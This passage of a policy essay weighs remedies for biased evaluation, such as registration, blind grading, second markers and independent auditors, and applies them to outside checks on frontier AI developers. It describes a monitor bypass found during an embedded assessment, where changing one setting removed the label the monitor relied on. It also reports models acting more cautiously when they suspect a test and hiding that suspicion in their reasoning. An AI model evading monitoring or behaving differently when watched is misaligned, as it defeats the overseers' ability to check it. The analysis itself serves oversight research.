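Other fields don't show the same pattern. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones, possibly because companies first registered the trials they expected to go well. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that registered studies had larger samples but no fewer positive results. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* also found that only about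 59% of the trials it covered were registered in advance.

Registration can stop a sincere tester from gradually favouring a convenient analysis, because the tester has to choose before anyone knows which analysis is convenient. It also lets anyone who compares the plan with the report see deliberate switching and missing results. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect in drug trials shrank after journals began to require registration, which fits this explanation.

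Registering a test plan doesn't fix its flaws. A developer could register a test with too few attempts and too little computing time, follow the plan exactly and still get a misleadingly low score. A registered test could also miss new dangers, as could the fixed tests that Anthropic gave up.

### Blind grading and second markers

People can't favour a side if they don't know which result would help it. This is the idea behind blind grading, in which the marker doesn't know whose work it is. The lawsuit experiments offer some support, since people who read the file before learning their side were less biased. Courts could do the same by having a go-between hire forensic experts, who would never learn which side was paying.

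An AI developer could mix a new model's answers with those of older models and competitors, remove the names, and ask biology experts to rate them all. The experts would not know which ratings affected the launch, though they might still recognise the new model by its style or guess that the best answers came from it. Blinding also guards against bias only in the ratings. Whoever chooses the tests and writes up the results usually knows which model is about to launch. Industry-sponsored drug trials, for example, had better blinding than other trials but still reached more favourable conclusions.

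A second marker helps most when the two markers don't share a stake in the result. Suppose a developer's employee marks a model's work 3 points too low on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 4 points. If a colleague with the same bias also marks the work, averaging their marks cuts the random error to 4/√2, or about 2.8 points. The average is still 3 points too low, but it now looks more reliable. If the second marker is an outsider with no bias, the average is only 1.5 points too low.

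Comparing the two sets of marks is even more useful than averaging them. If the employee and the outsider both mark 20 pieces of work and their random errors are independent, the standard error of the average difference between them is:

√(4² + 4²) / √20 ≈ 1.3 points

A lean of 3 points would therefore usually be noticeable after 20 pieces of work, far sooner than we could learn whether years of safety verdicts were right. But the comparison can't show which marker is closer to the truth unless there is good reason to trust one of them, as there was with the engineers in Gujarat.

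### What each remedy needs and what it stops

| Remedy | What it needs | Unnoticed bias | Deliberate misreporting | Selective publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and a neutral payer | Several competent judges, and a payer with no preferred answer | Probably reduces it | Reduces it, at least when combined with checks | No effect unless the judge controls publication |
| Repeat measurements | Something that others can soon measure again | Exposes it | Exposes and deters it | No effect on results that nobody reports |
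| Disclosure | A judge who can refuse the conflict, and readers who know how much to discount | Little evidence | Can reduce it or make it worse | No effect |
| Fixing the analysis in advance | A known measure, a public plan and someone to check it | Reduces it in the choice of analysis | Makes switching visible | Makes gaps visible |
| Blind grading | Work that hides whose it is | Reduces it in the marking | Reduces it in the marking | No effect |
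| Second marker | Another competent judge without the same stake | Exposes it | Exposes it | No effect |

Selective publication is the hardest of the three for a new judge to stop, because even an honest auditor can do nothing about a report that the regulator never receives. In Gujarat, roughly three in ten factories filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system didn't significantly change that. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty factories were among those that didn't file.

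## How far outside checks on AI developers go today

Pollution auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate once factories no longer chose or paid them and engineers repeated some of their measurements. No outside check on AI developers has all of these features. Reviewers gained much deeper access during 2026, and Anthropic gave up any veto over what one group publishes. But developers still choose most of their reviewers and rarely have to respond to their findings.

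### Who chooses the reviewers and who pays them

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

The developer usually decides whether to have an outside evaluation. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also recommends them "where appropriate" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes its members' practices. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may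 be more willing to invite reviewers when they expect good results.

METR doesn't take payment from developers, which avoids the most obvious financial conflict. But it still needs their permission and free access to their models, and it could lose these if it wrote a harsh report.

Commercial evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it admits that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture has many other clients and could survive without Anthropic's fees.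 But it also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and an alarming report could reduce that income.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It states that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and should never accept payment that depends on their findings. Banning such payment would not be enough by itself, since agents on a flat fee still favoured their own side in laboratory experiments.

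Government institutes don't depend on developers' money. The UK government has been building a large evaluation team since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. However, the institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, who therefore still influence what it sees.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | Must the developer respond? |
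|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not Anthropic, apart from free use of its models | Similar to an employee's | METR, though Anthropic can redact some information | No announced duty |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No settled rules | No announced duty |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement | The institute publishes some results | No |

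### Working inside the company

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested a model over an internet connection and saw little of the company itself. They could not check, for example, how well the company monitored the AI agents its staff used. An embedded assessment gives evaluators access to internal systems, documents and staff, usually in the company's offices.

METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. METR thought someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to notice this.

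The second assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits when they had more questions. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

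In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, committed the company to permanent embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Six METR evaluators have since started work there, and Anthropic can't veto their publications (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*). OpenAI's chief executive has promised evaluators similar access.

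The comparison with banks is only partly right. American bank supervisors are public officials with a legal right to be in the bank, while Anthropic invited its evaluators and could ask them to leave. Legal powers aren't enough, though, since German supervisors could reject a bank's risk model and still failed to catch risk estimates that were far too low.

### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States mostly require developers to describe and report their own safety work. The main exceptions are the EU's code of practice and a new act in Illinois. Companies that sign the EU code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models.

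California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They also write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, because otherwise it would have difficulty verifying much.

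New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

Illinois goes furthest, with an act that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Charnock and colleagues quote the clause requiring a developer to "retain a third party" to audit its compliance with the act. The developer therefore hires its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The audit also covers only compliance, not whether the developer's safety verdicts are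 right, so a company could follow a vague safety framework exactly, pass the audit and still misjudge a model.

Federal policy relies largely on voluntary compliance. The White House prefers the industry to police itself, Curi reports, and companies that signed its Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body of their own. Common standards would make it harder for each company to choose convenient tests, but all developers would gain from lenient standards, so a body they controlled would still have a conflict of interest.

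Anthropic has asked for stricter rules. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's June proposal would require the largest developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would create a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

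### Whether developers act on the findings

An accurate outside review makes a model safer only if someone acts on it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence that companies do. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They then narrowed down the findings in several steps:

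- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
- Of these, 211 were adverse. They rested on tests of an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
- Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.
- For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response by the company on the public record.

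A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments did little more than companies. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy in some documented way, and only one of the 40 involved binding action.

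This doesn't prove that developers ignored the 154 findings. They may have fixed a weakness quietly, because a public description would help attackers, or fixed it in the next model without crediting whoever found it. They may also have had good reasons to think a finding was wrong. Some reports came out only three months before the study, which left little time for a documented response.

The share of findings with a documented response depends on two things:

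documented share = share acted on × share of those actions that the company documents and attributes

For 25 of the 179 findings (14%), developers documented their action in the required way. That figure would result if they had acted on 70% of the findings and documented a fifth of those actions, or if they had acted on 20% and documented 70% of those. The study therefore can't show whether developers neglected most of the findings or acted on most of them without the required documentation.

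The definition of a response is also strict. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct parts of its pilot report on sabotage, but that probably wouldn't count, because a corrected report is not a new safeguard. Casper has something of a stake too, since he also worked on *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and *Frontier AI Auditing*, both of which recommend more outside checks.

Even so, if companies don't have to respond to findings, readers can't tell which ones a developer fixed and which it dismissed because they were unwelcome. To close this gap, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that a company document what it did about a finding and why, and send this to the evaluator and to a body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then test the model again and check whether the correction had caused new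 problems.

### A proposal for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal for outside checks. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss dangers that arise elsewhere. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

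Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for how much an audit can establish. They recommend the first, which was best practice when they wrote, as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly. They say the most advanced developers should reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

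Several of their recommendations would reduce the room for bias. Auditors could choose their own measures and criteria, so their findings would not depend on which tests the developer selected. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. A finding would expire when the assumptions behind it no longer held, which matters when a company changes its models every few weeks. People would have to wait a set period before moving between developers and auditors.

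They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That risk would give auditors a reason to be careful, as the engineers' visits did in Gujarat. Repeating some of an auditor's tests would be a more direct check, though.

The proposal is least definite about payment. Brundage and colleagues say alternatives to having the audited company pay urgently need to be explored, but for now they rely on standard contracts and mandatory disclosure of financial ties. Disclosure has a mixed record, though it can help when auditors are free to decline conflicts of interest. Some of the proposal's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

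### Objections to outside evaluators

The sharpest criticism of METR is that it is too close to the companies it reviews. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, and that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Curi reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

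METR replies that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer know best how to test its models. Charnock and colleagues agree that excluding everyone with past connections would be impractical, and they prefer waiting periods and disclosure.

Evaluators who work inside the company may become even closer to it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends. King's auditing game supports this worry, but a group of peers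 in the game offset the effect of contact with the manager. Embedded evaluators could get similar support by having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, or by rotating in and out.

Ties to effective altruism, many of whose supporters worry about AI, raise a different problem. An evaluator who shares those worries might exaggerate a danger, while one who is friends with the developer's staff might play it down, and there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. The best protection is probably to have several evaluators with different backgrounds and funders assess the same evidence. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also asks for several organisations to be involved and to publish where they disagree.

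There may not be enough qualified people for that. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Six METR evaluators can't cover nearly that many roles at a company of Anthropic's size. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, but reactors change far more slowly than AI models. Evaluation organisations may also have to take staff off pre-release testing.

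Secrecy limits even well-staffed reviews. Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose of a review. That seems too strict, because a full account of a weakness could help attackers. Still, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's AI research. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes a time limit on the redaction process, and Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

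Models can also change their behaviour when they suspect a test. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones didn't, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. Chiodo suggests observing models when they don't think anyone is watching. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, objects that random samples of ordinary use can't reveal new problems before they occur.

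Embedded evaluators could partly solve this problem by examining earlier versions of a model. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which remarks about being tested rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. If a model later learns not to voice such thoughts, an evaluator who sees only the finished version won't know that it ever had them.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to the whole approach, arguing that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies, so that critics have to show that a model is dangerous. This criticism is fair when a company may release anything that outsiders haven't proved unsafe. It applies less to audits in which the company must state why its model is safe and the auditors test that argument.

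### Remedies that nobody applies yet

As of early December 2026, the published arrangements for checking AI developers lack several remedies that are well supported by evidence or have long been used in other industries.

Nobody assigns evaluators at random and pays them from a common fund. Anthropic has proposed an assignment system but chose METR and Accenture itself. Nobody routinely repeats a random sample of an evaluator's tests, although different organisations sometimes test the same model. AI developers also don't face unannounced visits, which are standard in nuclear safeguards and food inspection. Charnock and colleagues think developers may be reluctant to accept such visits voluntarily, partly because secure access takes time to arrange.

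Developers publish some pass marks in advance, but none publicly registers a complete test plan. Reviewers of risk reports also read the developer's conclusion before forming their own, though they could judge the evidence first.

A single developer could make these last two changes with its next model, at little cost. Random assignment and a common fund would need several developers to cooperate or a government to require them. A binding duty to respond to findings would need a law or an enforceable contract.
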